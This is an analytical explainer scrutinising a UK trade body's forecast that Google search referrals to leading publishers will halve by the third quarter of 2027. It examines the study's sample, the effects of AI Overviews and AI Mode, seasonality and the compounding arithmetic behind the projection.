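# The forecast that Google search traffic to leading UK publishers will halve by the third quarter of 2027

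## What was forecast, and by whom?

Richard Reeves, managing director of the Association of Online Publishers (AOP), a British trade body, forecast on 20 July 2026 that visits from Google Search to leading UK publishers will halve between the first quarter of 2025 and the third quarter of 2027. He assumed, in Press Gazette, a news trade publication, that those visits will keep falling by 7.1% every quarter. The publishers own newspapers, magazines and specialist websites, and Google is their largest outside source of readers. Since the late summer of 2024, Google has been placing answers written by artificial intelligence (AI) above its search links. Publishers fear that people who read these answers will see no reason to click the links.

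The 7.1% comes from a single comparison in Reeves (2026), *Google search traffic to leading UK publishers set to halve*. Visits from Google's organic (unpaid) results to eight publishing groups fell by that much between the first and second quarters of 2025. The article's next sentence begins "If this trajectory is sustained" and then forecasts the halving. The headline omits that condition, and most people would take "set to halve" to mean that the matter is more or less settled. Reeves also wrote that the projection leaves out any further loss of returning readers as AI use becomes a habit, and that Google's plans for its search engine make a faster decline reasonable to expect.

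The forecast had been circulating for some weeks by then. David Buttle, the study's author, presented the findings on 14 May 2026 at AOP's *The post-search publishing playbook* (2026), a morning of talks for publishers in London. A write-up by Reeves, in *AOP CRUNCH*, followed on 10 June in InPublishing's *Artificial intelligence* section. It gives the baseline for the halving, which the Press Gazette article omits, as the first quarter of 2025. In the AOP's last article for Press Gazette, on 27 July, the claim had become that traffic "could halve by the end of 2027", which is more tentative and sets the deadline one quarter later.

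Reeves is also somewhat inconsistent about what will halve, referring variously to search traffic, referral traffic and pageviews delivered by Google. Referral traffic means visits that reach a site through a link elsewhere. A pageview is one page loaded, and a visit, or session, may contain several. Visits and pageviews therefore fall at the same rate only if visitors from Google keep opening the same number of pages per visit. The 7.1% describes organic search referrals, so the fairest test of the forecast is whether those referrals in July to September 2027 are at most half their level in January to March 2025. Five of the ten quarters between those dates had passed when the Press Gazette article came out, but Reeves gave no traffic figures later than June 2025.

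Reeves opened his article by attributing the decline in search traffic to the growing use of AI, but his projection covers only how fast traffic will fall. Traffic could halve on schedule for reasons that have little to do with AI, and AI answers could be doing real damage even if total traffic falls more slowly than 7.1% a quarter.

### The trade body, the consultant and the dispute with Google

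Press Gazette ran the article under the label "Comment". It was the first of three presenting the results of the AOP's own research, the "Artificial Intelligence Publisher Impact Study". The second, *Unreliable AI answers are ‘good enough’ for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026), came out on 22 July and the third on 27 July. The AOP reposted all three on its own site in September under new headlines. It retitled the first as a piece about survival strategies and dropped the 2027 date from the headline.

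The AOP was founded in 2002. On its *About us* page, it says it promotes the interests of digital publishers, including through regular dialogue with government. Its *Publisher Members* page lists a board drawn from most of the big British publishers, including the Guardian, the Telegraph, News UK, Reach, Mail Metro Media, Immediate and Bauer Media.

Two outside firms did the research. Ipsos, the market research company, surveyed 1,000 people in the UK about how they use AI tools and search. DJB Strategies, a small consultancy that Buttle founded, analysed the publishers' traffic, and the forecast is based on that analysis. Buttle previously ran public affairs and platform strategy at the Financial Times. His work there included AI licensing negotiations, according to the AOP's *David Buttle* profile. He also writes a column for Press Gazette and sits on the board of the Independent Publishers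 Alliance, which campaigns for smaller publishers.

These connections matter because the AOP and the Alliance are parties to a dispute. In October 2025 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's competition regulator, designated Google as having "strategic market status" in general search, a legal finding that allows it to impose rules on the company's conduct. In January 2026 it proposed rules on Google's use of publishers' content in AI features. The AOP (2026) replied in February that the CMA should require fair payment for content immediately rather than a year later. It also backed calls for Google to separate its crawlers, the programs that fetch web pages, so that publishers could refuse the AI crawler and still appear in ordinary search.

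The AOP also signed a joint submission, *Response to the Competition and Market Authority's (CMA) Consultation*, from the independent press regulator Impress. The Independent Publishers Alliance was another signatory. The signatories went further, asking the CMA to make Google's AI search features generate rather than replace visits to publishers.

The CMA gave publishers part of what they wanted in its *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), a decision of 3 June. Google must let publishers withhold their content from its AI features and may not penalise them in ordinary search results for doing so. The CMA expects this to strengthen publishers' position in negotiating deals with Google, but it deferred further measures on a "fair exchange of value". The Independent Media Association's *Publishers urge CMA to rethink Google AI Overviews rules* reports that a law firm wrote to the CMA on 10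 July on behalf of the Independent Publishers Alliance and others, arguing that the new rules leave the basic competition problem unsolved. The halving forecast appeared in Press Gazette on 20 July.

The AOP had a clear interest in a large number, because a greater projected loss of visits strengthens the case that Google should pay for what it uses. The third article in the series makes roughly that case, and criticises the secrecy around individual licensing deals for making it harder for publishers to act together. But the AOP also had reasons for caution. Google is one of its partners and supports the series of events at which Buttle presented the study. The AOP's members also sell advertising on the strength of their audiences, and it does them no obvious good to tell advertisers that those audiences are about to shrink. These interests don't make the 7.1% wrong, but the figure comes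 from one side of an argument about money, so the choice of which quarters to compare and what to project from them deserves a closer look than a headline usually gets.

Google described the same features quite differently in its March 2026 response to the CMA. It said that AI answers make links to sources more prominent, and it promised publishers new ways to opt out.

### From a search to a publisher's income

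To show a publisher's page in its search results, Google first fetches the page with its crawler and adds it to its index. Publishers have generally allowed this without charge because they got visitors in return. *The tiger awakes*, a commentary on the CMA's rules by the law firm Steptoe, calls this exchange a quid pro quo and describes AI answers as closer to a one-way street, because people may not visit the publisher's site if the answer on Google's own page is good enough.

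The number of visits a publisher gets from search depends on how often people search for topics it covers, how often its link appears in the results, and what share of those appearances lead to a click (the click-through rate). A hypothetical cookery site that appears in the results of 100,000 searches a month, with a click-through rate of 5%, gets 5,000 sessions. If visitors open 1.6 pages on average and advertising earns £10 per thousand pageviews, the site records 8,000 pageviews and earns £80. If an AI answer at the top of the page lowered the click-through rate to 4%, the same searches would produce 4,000 sessions, 6,400 pageviews and £64. Income would fall by a fifth with no change in the number of searches or the site's ranking.

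Reeves says the sites most exposed to a loss of search traffic are those that depend on programmatic advertising, which software sells automatically each time a page loads. Publishers with paying readers have more protection, though future subscribers may still first find them through Google.

A zero-click search is one that ends without a click to any outside website. Publishers can also lose a visit when someone asks ChatGPT instead of searching Google. Both appear in a publisher's traffic figures in much the same way, as fewer visits from Google.

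Google supplies only part of publishers' traffic, so halving it would not halve their readership. The joint submission to the CMA cites the regulator's estimate that 37% of referrals to publishers come from Google, more than from all other third-party sources combined. Both parts of that statement can be true only if the total includes people who go straight to a publisher's site or app. The 37% is an average, and some of the smaller publishers behind the submission say search supplies up to 90% of their traffic.

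### AI Overviews, AI Mode and Discover

Three Google products come up repeatedly in arguments over publishers' traffic, and they work in different ways.

An AI Overview is a written summary that Google places above the list of links on the ordinary results page. It appears without the user asking for it, but only for certain queries. When testing began in the UK, a Google executive in the BBC's *Google using AI to come up with search answers in UK trial* gave the example of how to get marks off painted walls. The summary also contains links. Google's *New ways to connect to the web with AI Overviews* reports that people who click through from a page with an Overview tend to spend longer on the site they reach. That may well be true, but the publishers' complaint is about the people who don't click.

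AI Mode replaces the list of search results with a single written answer that includes links. *Google Search* (Budaraju, 2025), Google's announcement of the UK launch, describes it as a tab on the results page and a feature of the Google app. The system breaks a question into subtopics, runs many searches at once, and composes the answer. The user can then ask follow-up questions without starting again. If the system has low confidence in its answer, it shows a set of web results instead. This matters to publishers because a reader dissatisfied with an AI Overview can scroll down to a column of links, which AI Mode lacks.

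Google Discover is a feed of suggested articles that appears in Google's mobile apps without the reader searching for anything. It can send a publisher a great many readers one week and few the next. In his column *Why publishers should worry about growing reliance on Google Discover*, Buttle calls dependence on the feed "increasingly precarious". Analysts usually count Discover separately from search, as the University of Oxford's *News publishers expect search traffic to fall by more than 40%* does. The AOP's forecast covers only search, so a publisher could lose half its search visits and see a larger or much smaller drop in its total traffic from Google, depending on how its Discover traffic changed.

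How well a fall in search traffic in early 2025 can guide expectations for 2027 depends partly on when AI Overviews and AI Mode reached the UK. SiliconANGLE's *Google rolls out AI Overviews to more countries amid publisher scrutiny* (2024) and Iu's *Google rolls out AI Overviews to six more markets including UK* reported the launch of AI Overviews at the time, and Google's own dated announcement covers AI Mode.

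| Date | What happened | Source |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Google starts testing AI-written answers on a small share of logged-in UK users | BBC; Iu |
| May 2024 | AI Overviews launch in the United States | Google |
| 15 August 2024 | Google announces AI Overviews for the UK and five other countries, with a gradual rollout over several weeks | SiliconANGLE; Google |
| January to June 2025 | The two quarters that the AOP study compares | Reeves |
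| 28 July 2025 | AI Mode begins to roll out in the UK | Budaraju |

AI Overviews had thus been available in the UK for some months before the study's first quarter began, so the 7.1% does not compare search before AI with search after it. Reeves argues that Google greatly expanded the feature in the second quarter of 2025, and that the study therefore compares a period with some AI Overviews to a period with more of them. If Reeves is right, the figure reflects a burst of expansion, and the fall could slow once Google has put an Overview on most of the queries that suit one.

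AI Mode could make the decline faster than projected. It reached UK users four weeks after the study's traffic data end, so the 7.1% excludes any effect it has had on their clicks. The projection takes the rate of decline from a quarter when British searchers had only AI Overviews and applies it to more than two years in which they have had AI Mode as well.

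## How did the study measure Google traffic, and what did it find?

David Buttle compared the first two quarters of 2025 across 147 web domains belonging to the eight publishing groups. The groups recorded 10.8 billion pageviews over those six months. Buttle also sorted the traffic by topic, such as sport or politics, and by type of content, such as opinion pieces or how-to guides, to find which kinds of page were losing visitors.

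Buttle left out what Reeves calls "long-tail URLs", pages that each get only a few visits and make up much of a newspaper's archive. The pages he kept accounted for about 80% of total traffic. It isn't clear whether the 10.8 billion pageviews were counted before or after this cut. If before, the analysis covers about 8.6 billion; if after, the groups had about 13.5 billion altogether. Either way, random variation shouldn't affect the overall result much, though it could have a considerable effect in the smaller categories. The 10.8 billion presumably also includes pageviews from readers who didn't come through Google, and Reeves doesn't say how many came from search.

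The full study does not appear to be public. The AOP's website offers "top line findings" and a link to Reeves's article in Press Gazette. Reeves does not name the eight groups in that article or his others. Executives from Bauer, Immediate, Future and the Independent spoke at the AOP event where Buttle presented the results, but their companies did not necessarily take part in the study.

Reeves also doesn't explain how Buttle combined the groups' figures, and the method can change the result a lot. Suppose one publisher's visits from Google fall from 100 million to 96 million, a drop of 4%, and a smaller publisher's fall from 10 million to 8 million, a drop of 20%. Adding the visits together gives a fall of 5.5%, because the larger publisher accounts for most of the total. Averaging the two percentages gives 12%. In his first article, Reeves writes that referrals fell by 7.1% "across all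 participants", which sounds like the visits were added together. In his second, he calls the same figure an "average reduction", which could be either method.

### News publishers and the rest

Visits from Google fell at all eight groups, so the 7.1% fall wasn't due to a single publisher. News publishers lost around 5% of these visits on average, while the others lost 18%. Reeves calls the others "consumer/B2B", meaning publishers of consumer titles, such as lifestyle magazines, and business-to-business titles, which are for people in a particular trade.

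The three percentages together give a rough idea of how much each kind of publisher contributed to the headline figure. If *w* is the weight of the consumer and B2B publishers, then

5% × (1 − *w*) + 18% × *w* = 7.1%

and *w* comes to about 16%. This is an inference, since the AOP has released no weights, and "around 5%" is a loose figure to build on. If the true loss for news publishers was anywhere between 4.5% and 5.5%, the weight could be anything from 13% to 19%.

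A plain average of the eight groups would give an overall fall of 6.6% if one of them were consumer or B2B, and 8.3% if two were. Neither is very close to 7.1%, so Buttle probably weighted the groups by their traffic or averaged across the 147 domains. If the average was across domains, about 24 of them would belong to consumer and B2B publishers.

On either reading, the headline figure mostly reflects losses at news publishers. If the sample had been split evenly between news publishers and magazine or trade publishers, the same rates of loss would have produced an overall fall of 11.5% and put the forecast halving much earlier. The 7.1% is a poor guide for any particular publisher, because a typical newspaper in the study lost less than that in the quarter and a typical magazine or trade publisher lost more than twice as much.

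American figures from about the same time show a similar gap. Digital Content Next (DCN), a US trade body, collected data from 19 of its member companies for May and June 2025. Press Gazette reported that referrals from Google Search were down 7% on a year earlier at news publishers and 14% at the others, with a median fall of 10% overall. Because DCN compared the same months in both years, the time of year can't explain the difference between the two kinds of publisher.

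DCN has much the same stake in the subject as the AOP. Its chief executive, Kint (2025), in *Facts*, called the numbers "damning" and blamed AI Overviews. Still, two trade bodies in different countries found that publishers outside news were losing more, which makes it less likely that the British split merely reflects which eight groups took part. The AOP's participants lost traffic faster, falling 7.1% between one quarter and the next, while DCN's members were down by a median of 10% after a year.

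### Results by topic and type of content

The results by topic are much more mixed than the overall fall would suggest.

| Topic | Change from first to second quarter of 2025 |
|---|---|
| Sport | +37% |
| Travel | +22% |
| Health and wellness | +7% |
| News | +2% |
| Politics | −7% |
| Finance and business | −23% |
| Technology | −28% |

Reeves says that every other topic except news fell too, but gives no figures for them. News as a topic grew by 2%, even though news publishers lost about 5% of their visits. Both can be true because newspaper websites also cover subjects such as personal finance, gadgets and recipes, and can lose readers for those while keeping readers for news.

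The table is harder to reconcile with the 7.1% fall. If news brought in half of all visits and grew by 2%, everything else must have fallen by about 16%, even though that includes sport and travel, which grew strongly. Technology and finance would have to be very large to lower the total that much, which seems a little surprising in a sample made up mainly of news publishers. Reeves doesn't give the size of any topic, so this can't be ruled out.

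Part of the trouble may be that the topic figures measure something slightly different. Reeves calls them a split of "sessions" but doesn't say that the sessions began on Google. If they include readers who typed in a newspaper's address or opened its app, some of the growth in sport could have nothing to do with search. He probably means visits from Google, since he uses the figures to argue that news is relatively safe from AI answers. But the sample size is in pageviews, the headline fall is in referrals and the topic results are in sessions, so relating them takes some guesswork.

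For type of content, Reeves refers more clearly to traffic from Google.

| Type of content | Change from first to second quarter of 2025 |
|---|---|
| Opinion and commentary | +4% |
| Interviews | +1% |
| Product reviews | −1% |
| Reportage | −4% |
| Guides and how-to articles | down more than 20% |

Reportage (ordinary news reports and similar factual stories) brought in more traffic than all the other types combined. Its 4% fall is therefore the most important number in the table, though the how-to result gets more attention. Reeves gave the how-to figure as 20% in his earlier write-up for InPublishing, so "more than 20%" probably means only slightly more.

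These numbers fit a total fall of 7.1% only if how-to guides received somewhere between a fifth and a quarter of the visits from Google. Traffic to opinion, interviews and reviews hardly changed, and traffic to reportage fell by less than the total, so the guides would have to account for most of the remaining loss. A fifth or more of visits is a lot for publishers who mainly produce news, but it is possible, given how many people search for recipes or for help with a phone. If the guides' share was smaller, some type of content that Reeves doesn't report must have done badly.

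Buttle also combined the two classifications, for example to separate how-to guides about finance from those about food. Among the biggest changes, visits from Google to news interviews rose by 63% and visits to health and wellness analysis rose by 46%. Visits to how-to guides fell by 52% in finance and business and by 54% in food and drink.

These figures support only limited conclusions. Reeves mentions at least eight topics and six types of content, which makes 48 possible combinations, but he reports only four, chosen because they were extreme. Some of the 48 must contain very few articles. A single very popular interview could raise the figure for news interviews sharply in one quarter, and the figure would drop back in the next. The two how-to results are more credible than the two increases, because how-to guides also fell overall, whereas interviews overall rose by only 1% and health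 and wellness by 7%.

### Does the pattern point to AI answers?

The AOP attributes the differences to AI Overviews replacing some kinds of page more easily than others. Reeves suggests that news publishers lost less because Google has "tighter guardrails" around news, meaning it is more cautious about showing AI summaries for searches about current events. "Evergreen" articles, which stay useful for months or years, are easier for an AI system to combine into a single answer. For example, a summary can replace an article on how long to boil an egg more easily than it can replace a columnist's opinion piece.

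People who manage search traffic for publishers have noticed something similar. Carly Steven of the Daily Mail told Tobitt (2026), in *‘Search isn’t dead, it’s fragmenting’*, that breaking news "still rarely triggers" AI summaries. Searches with a short factual answer, such as "Ed Sheeran wife", are among the most likely to produce one. Stuart Forrest of Bauer told Tobitt that traffic losses are typically higher for service journalism, the practical advice that fills many magazines, where the facts are less open to debate.

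Semrush and Datos, two companies that analyse search and web traffic, found that news and sport were the categories least affected by the spread of AI Overviews, according to Digiday's *One year in*. This gives the explanation a reasonable basis outside the AOP's own study, and the steep fall in how-to guides is what one would expect if it were true.

Other results don't fit this explanation well. Much travel writing is evergreen advice of the kind AI systems are supposed to absorb, yet travel traffic rose by 22%. Health and wellness also rose, though many health articles answer simple factual questions. The absence of AI Overviews can't explain why sport grew by 37%, because it would only help publishers keep the visits they already had. Something else must have increased the traffic, most likely the time of year or the events of that spring. The same factor could also have reduced traffic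 to other topics, so it isn't safe to attribute all of the decreases to AI.

Reeves counts interviews among the formats that AI can't easily replace, and visits to them rose by 1% overall. But if visits to news interviews rose by 63%, interviews on other subjects must have done much worse. If news interviews accounted for a fifth of all interview visits, visits to the rest would have fallen by about 14%. With any share above 2%, they would have fallen at least slightly. The overall rise might therefore be due more to a few popular news interviews than to any general resistance to AI among interviews.

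In the Ipsos survey, which *Google may buy publishers time* (Buttle, 2026) dates to 2026, an AI Overview reduced people's stated willingness to click by 18%. (The 18% fall among consumer and B2B publishers is a separate measurement.) If Overviews reduced visits only by that amount, adding one to every cooking search would cut visits to food how-tos by 18%, far less than the 54% in the study. Either AI Overviews affect these searches much more than people said they would, or other things also reduced visits, such as fewer searches or lower positions in the results.

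Changes in ranking seem less likely to explain the overall fall. Google regularly updates how it ranks results, and an update tends to help some sites at the expense of others. AOP's *Q3 steering group meeting notes* describe "highly varied results across publishers" after one set of updates, with some members gaining a lot of traffic. In the study, all eight groups lost visits, which looks more like a change affecting publishers in general. That could still include a ranking change that favoured some other kind of site, such as forums or shops.

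To separate these causes, Buttle would need to know which searches produced an AI Overview in each quarter. He could then compare searches that gained an Overview with similar searches that didn't, and see whether clicks fell more in the first group. The AOP hasn't published a comparison of this kind. The breakdown gives a plausible account of where AI answers might be reducing traffic most, but it doesn't measure the size of their effect.

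### Who and what the sample leaves out

Reeves acknowledges that the participants come from the "premium end of the industry" and don't represent smaller publishers. The study's 10.8 billion pageviews, across 147 domains and 181 days, average roughly 400,000 per domain per day. Chartbeat, a company that measures audiences for publishers, classes any site with more than 100,000 pageviews a day as large. Some of the 147 domains are no doubt much smaller than the average, but the study mostly covers big websites.

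Small sites seem to be doing considerably worse. Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026) uses Chartbeat data covering two years. Over that period, according to Neowin's *AI Overviews are crushing small publishers as Google search traffic drops*, sites with 1,000 to 10,000 daily pageviews lost 60% of their Google referrals, compared with 47% for medium-sized sites and 22% for large ones. The forecast concerns only "leading" publishers, so anyone who applies the 7.1% to a local news site or a one-person food blog is likely to underestimate the loss.

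Removing rarely visited pages could bias the result in either direction. For example, an old guide to bleeding a radiator no longer appears on a front page, so most of its few readers probably find it through a search engine. If AI answers are replacing such guides, leaving them out makes the fall look smaller than it was.

The opposite could happen if Buttle chose which pages to keep by their popularity in the first quarter. A big news story from January attracts few readers by May, whatever Google does, so traffic to the winter's most popular pages will nearly always fall by the spring. Choosing the pages separately for each quarter, or by their total traffic over the six months, would avoid most of this problem. Reeves doesn't say which method Buttle used.

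The results also depend on how much the publishers wrote. If a group published twice as many sports articles in the second quarter, its visits to sports pages could rise even if each article got fewer readers than before. Reeves warns publishers against defending their traffic by producing more pages in the areas where they are losing visits, because views per page then fall. The published figures are for total visits, so we can't tell from them whether any of the eight groups was already doing this.

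Google's Discover feed may also have affected the figures, because publishers' analytics software doesn't always separate it reliably from search. AOP's *Q2 steering group meeting notes*, which probably date from 2025, record that Discover traffic fell from late April, by up to 20% for some members. The drops were largest in regional news, entertainment and personal finance. If Buttle's data included some Discover visits, part of the apparent fall in search traffic, and perhaps part of the 23% fall in finance and business, would actually be a fall in Discover traffic.

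## How does a 7.1% fall become a halving by late 2027?

Reeves gives the size of the fall and the date of the halving but leaves out the arithmetic between them, which isn't hard to reconstruct. Set the visits that publishers got from Google Search in the first quarter of 2025 at 100, and suppose that every later quarter brings 7.1% fewer than the one before. Each quarter then keeps 92.9% of the previous quarter's visits, so after *n* quarters the level is

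100 × 0.929ⁿ

This first drops below 50 in the third quarter of 2027, the date Reeves gives.

| Quarter | Quarters after the baseline | Search visits (Q1 2025 = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Q1 2025 | 0 | 100.0 |
| Q2 2025 | 1 | 92.9 |
| Q3 2025 | 2 | 86.3 |
| Q4 2025 | 3 | 80.2 |
| Q1 2026 | 4 | 74.5 |
| Q2 2026 | 5 | 69.2 |
| Q3 2026 | 6 | 64.3 |
| Q4 2026 | 7 | 59.7 |
| Q1 2027 | 8 | 55.5 |
| Q2 2027 | 9 | 51.5 |
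| Q3 2027 | 10 | 47.9 |

Only the first two rows are measurements. The other nine repeat the change between them.

The falls get smaller along this path, from 7.1 points in the first quarter to 3.7 in the last, because each 7.1% applies to a smaller number. If traffic instead lost 7.1 points every quarter, it would reach 50.3 at the end of 2026 and 43.2 in the first quarter of 2027. That is at least half a year earlier than Reeves's date, so he or Buttle almost certainly compounded the percentage. Compounding is more cautious and more sensible, since losing 7.1 points every quarter would take search traffic to zero by the end of 2028.

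A 7.1% fall each quarter compounds to 25.5% over four quarters, which makes the assumption look more demanding than the quarterly figure does. By comparison, Chartbeat recorded a 17% fall for European publishers in the year to November 2025, according to Tobitt.

### Half of which quarter?

If the halving is measured from the second quarter of 2025, the latest with data, instead of from Reeves's baseline, it comes later. Half of that quarter's 92.9 is about 46.5, and the path doesn't fall that low until the fourth quarter of 2027, when it reaches 44.5. This would fit the "end of 2027" in the AOP's third article for Press Gazette, though Reeves may have been rounding.

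The baseline matters more to people who read the forecast when it came out in July 2026, because they could easily take "set to halve by Q3 2027" to mean that publishers would lose half their current search traffic within about a year. On the forecast path, traffic is already down to 64.3 in the third quarter of 2026 and falls by about another 25%, to 47.9, over the following year. It would not reach half its summer 2026 level until the first quarter of 2029.

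A publisher whose search visits had followed the path to 64.3 could mistakenly budget for half of that, or about 32, which is a third below the level the AOP's assumption implies.

### Other rates of decline

For a steady quarterly fall *r*, written as a decimal, the number of quarters it takes traffic to halve is

*n* = ln 2 ÷ −ln(1 − *r*)

where ln is the natural logarithm. A fall of 7.1% gives 9.4, so the tenth quarter is the first with traffic below half.

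| Quarterly fall | Where the rate comes from | Quarters to halve | First quarter below half |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1% | Headline fall, if the season caused three points of it | 16.6 | Q2 2029 |
| 5% | News publishers in the study | 13.5 | Q3 2028 |
| 7.1% | Headline fall | 9.4 | Q3 2027 |
| 10.1% | Headline fall, if the season hid three points more | 6.5 | Q4 2026 |
| 18% | Consumer and B2B publishers in the study | 3.5 | Q1 2026 |

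Only quarterly declines between about 6.7% and 7.4% put the halving in the third quarter of 2027. A change of half a percentage point in either direction shifts the date by one quarter, and the AOP has published no error range for the 7.1%. A forecast of "2027 or 2028" would have been easier to defend than one naming a specific quarter.

Overestimating the quarterly fall also shifts the halving date more than underestimating it by the same amount. A fall three percentage points smaller than 7.1% would delay the halving by seven quarters, while one three points larger would bring it forward by only three. If the 7.1% is as likely to be too high as too low, the halving could be late by more than it could be early.

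At the rate in the 18% row, the consumer and B2B publishers would have lost 55% of their search visits by the first quarter of 2026. The AOP could have checked this before Buttle presented the study in May, because those publishers must have known by then whether their search visits had fallen by anything like that much.

Applying a single rate to both kinds of publisher also makes the total fall slightly too fast. Publishers losing 18% a quarter soon account for much less of the traffic, so the overall rate of decline moves towards the news publishers' 5%. Suppose consumer and B2B publishers began with 16% of the visits, the share that the study's percentages imply if Buttle weighted by traffic. Projecting the two kinds separately and adding them together gives 52.4% of the starting traffic in the third quarter of 2027 and 49.5% in the fourth, so the halving comes one quarter later than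 in the headline forecast.

### Winter compared with spring

The projection's biggest weakness is that the 7.1% compares January to March with April to June. People search for different things in those months, and the total number of visits may differ too, with or without AI. Working out how much of the fall was seasonal would require figures for at least the same two quarters of an earlier year, which the AOP has not published.

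The Office for National Statistics (ONS), the UK's official statistics agency, adjusts its figures for the season so that people can compare one quarter with the next. In the version it uses for most economic data, it treats each observed figure as a product of three things: an underlying trend, a seasonal effect and irregular events. For the AOP's two quarters that means

0.929 = change in trend × change in season × irregular change

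The forecast treats the second and third terms as exactly 1, which attributes the whole fall to the trend. One comparison can't show whether that is right, because many combinations of the three terms multiply to 0.929. Repeating a term ten times makes sense only for the trend, since a seasonal drop in the spring, for example, normally reverses later in the year.

Compounding a quarterly fall can be badly misleading if the figure isn't seasonally adjusted. The ONS reports that in the two years before the pandemic, unadjusted British GDP fell by an average of 3.4% in the first quarter. Compounded every quarter, that fall would halve the economy in about five years. After seasonal adjustment, GDP grew by an average of 0.3% in those same quarters.

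Publishers' traffic is seasonal. Ozone, an advertising platform that works with premium British publishers, describes the pattern in guides for advertisers. According to its *Planning ahead 2025*, pageviews for personal finance rise by nearly 30% in January on a four-year average, travel by almost 25% and healthy living by around half. The finance figure suggests that some of the 23% fall in finance and business in the AOP study could reflect the end of a New Year surge.

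Travel and health fit less well, because they also jump in January but grew between the first and second quarters in the study. Ozone's *Planning ahead for 2026* partly explains the growth in health, as it finds that fitness content does better from mid-spring through the summer. Ozone's figures cover pageviews from all sources, and a jump in January is little guide to how the first quarter as a whole compares with the second. But the figures show that seasonal swings in single topics can be several times larger than 7.1%.

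Sport traffic rose by 37% in the study, and spring includes the end of the football season, the Grand National and the Masters. If a good part of that rise was seasonal, the underlying fall in total traffic was worse than 7.1%. The finance figures suggest the opposite, that the underlying fall was smaller. Without data from earlier years, we can't tell which effect was larger, so the table above has a row for each. As an illustration, if the season took three points off traffic in the second quarter, the underlying fall was about 4.1% and the halving comes in the second quarter of 2029. If it added three points, the underlying fall was about 10.1% and the halving comes in the fourth quarter of 2026. If traffic normally dips by 7.1% in spring, there was no underlying decline.

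The number of days in each quarter also affects the forecast. The first quarter of 2025 had 90 days and the second had 91. If the AOP compared quarterly totals, visits per day fell by 8.1%, and repeating that rate brings the halving forward to the second quarter of 2027. Easter is another complication, which the ONS mentions because the holiday can fall in March or April. In 2025 it was on 20 April, so searches for Easter recipes and days out count mainly towards the second quarter. In 2024 Easter Sunday was on 31 March, in the first quarter.

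Irregular events are harder to correct for. Donald Trump returned to the White House in the first quarter of 2025, and Pope Francis died in the second. Both events sent large numbers of people to news sites, but those increases are no help in predicting traffic in 2027.

DCN's year-on-year figures avoid most of the seasonal problem. Their median fall of 10% works out at 2.6% a quarter if spread evenly over the year, and at that rate traffic would take about six and a half years to halve. An even fall is doubtful, though, because AI Overviews only launched in the United States in May 2024 and much of the fall could have come late in the year. DCN's members were also mostly American, and the median company's fall may differ from the fall in their total traffic.

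The American data also show how much traffic varies from week to week. News publishers were down 7% over the eight weeks, but *Google's push to AI hurts publisher traffic* (Kint, 2025) reports a fall of 16% in the week of 25 May alone. Using a full quarter smooths out weeks like that but not differences between quarters, and the AOP's forecast is based on the difference between just two quarters.

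### A trend or a single drop

Even if the whole 7.1% fall was real and not seasonal, it could have been a one-off. Statisticians call it a level shift when a series drops to a lower level and continues from there.

Reeves attributes the fall to a burst of new AI Overviews that spring, so it may have been a one-time drop. Visits would keep falling at the same rate only if Google kept adding Overviews at a similar pace, or if people became steadily less likely to click when they saw one. Otherwise, traffic would settle at around 93% of its earlier level.

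By early 2026 the expansion of Overviews seems to have slowed, at least for some publishers. Carly Steven of the Daily Mail told Tobitt that Overviews had levelled off at around 12% of the UK mobile searches the paper tracks, excluding those with a brand name. That was lower than in mid-2024. Stuart Forrest of Bauer also saw "some flattening". Both companies were tracking their own search terms, and people may still click less often as they get used to the summaries. But the expansion was the obvious reason to expect the same fall every quarter, and that reason had weakened by the time the forecast appeared.

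*Damped trend Modelling*, a paper on forecasting methods, cites a large forecasting competition, published in 1982, in which extending a straight-line trend indefinitely often gave forecasts that were too optimistic or too pessimistic. The paper describes the remedy, which is to make the trend fade a little with each step into the future.

The AOP's result changes greatly if the quarterly percentage falls shrink even slightly over time. If each fall is nine tenths of the one before, so that 7.1% is followed by 6.4% and then 5.8%, traffic in the third quarter of 2027 is 62% of its starting level instead of 48%, and it doesn't halve until 2032. If each fall is eight tenths of the one before, traffic levels off at about 70% and never halves. Nobody has estimated how much, if at all, the falls in publishers' search traffic are shrinking, and two quarters of data aren't enough to do so.

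A recent projection of falling search click-through rates went wrong almost immediately. Seer Interactive's *AIO Impact on Google CTR* (2026) covers the rates for 53 brands throughout 2025. Seer used data from the end of that year to predict that the rates would keep falling in 2026, but they rose in the first two months. The brands aren't necessarily publishers, and two months is a short time.

### The AOP's case for a faster fall

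Reeves thinks the steady rate may be too optimistic, first because people's habits may change. His second article reports that, in the Ipsos survey, about a quarter of people who used AI Mode roughly once a month ended their search there, compared with almost 40% of daily users. If occasional users become daily users and behave like them, the share who go on to do something else falls from about 75% to 60%, a drop of a fifth.

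The survey compared different people at one time and didn't follow anyone as their use increased. People may use AI Mode every day because they are already happy to stop at an AI answer, in which case daily use wouldn't make other people stop there.

Reeves's second reason is that Google intends to make AI Mode central to search, but the survey supports this one less. Of those shown an ordinary results page without an AI summary, 41% said they would click at least one news or media link, compared with 34% of those shown an AI Overview and 37% of those shown AI Mode. If people acted as they answered, moving them from ordinary results to AI Mode would reduce the number who click by about a tenth, while moving them from a page with an Overview would increase it by slightly less than a tenth. These figures are stated intentions, and they count someone who would click one link the same as someone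 who would click five. Reeves also warns that AI Mode could send fewer people to other sites if Google makes it more like ChatGPT, where only 26% said they would click.

Buttle sounded less alarmed a few months later. In October 2026 he wrote that AI Mode continues to send publishers a meaningful share of traffic and that Google's approach may buy them more time to adapt, though he also called it a "substantially degraded" version of the old exchange of content for visits. Search traffic could halve and still be important to publishers, but it is hard to read his article as a prediction that the decline is about to speed up.

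If each quarter's percentage fall were a tenth larger than the one before, traffic would halve in the fourth quarter of 2026, only three quarters ahead of the forecast. If each fall were instead a tenth smaller than the one before, as in the example above, the halving would come five years later than forecast.

### What a sounder forecast would need

The easiest improvement would have been to ask the eight groups for their search visits in the first two quarters of 2023 and 2024. Publishers normally keep such records for years. AI Overviews hadn't launched in the UK in either spring, apart from a small test in 2024. If visits had fallen by about 3% between the first and second quarters of both years, it would be reasonable to treat about three points of the 7.1% as seasonal.

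The AOP has published a change between two quarters, which is too little data for a proper seasonal forecast. The textbook chapter *Know your time series* gives a minimum of nine quarters for one common method that allows for seasons, and more if the data are noisy. That minimum comes from *Minimum Sample Size requirements for Seasonal Forecasting Models* (Hyndman and Kostenko, 2007), which adds that meeting it doesn't guarantee a good estimate of the seasonal pattern. The ONS says it can take three to five years of data to establish a new pattern fully.

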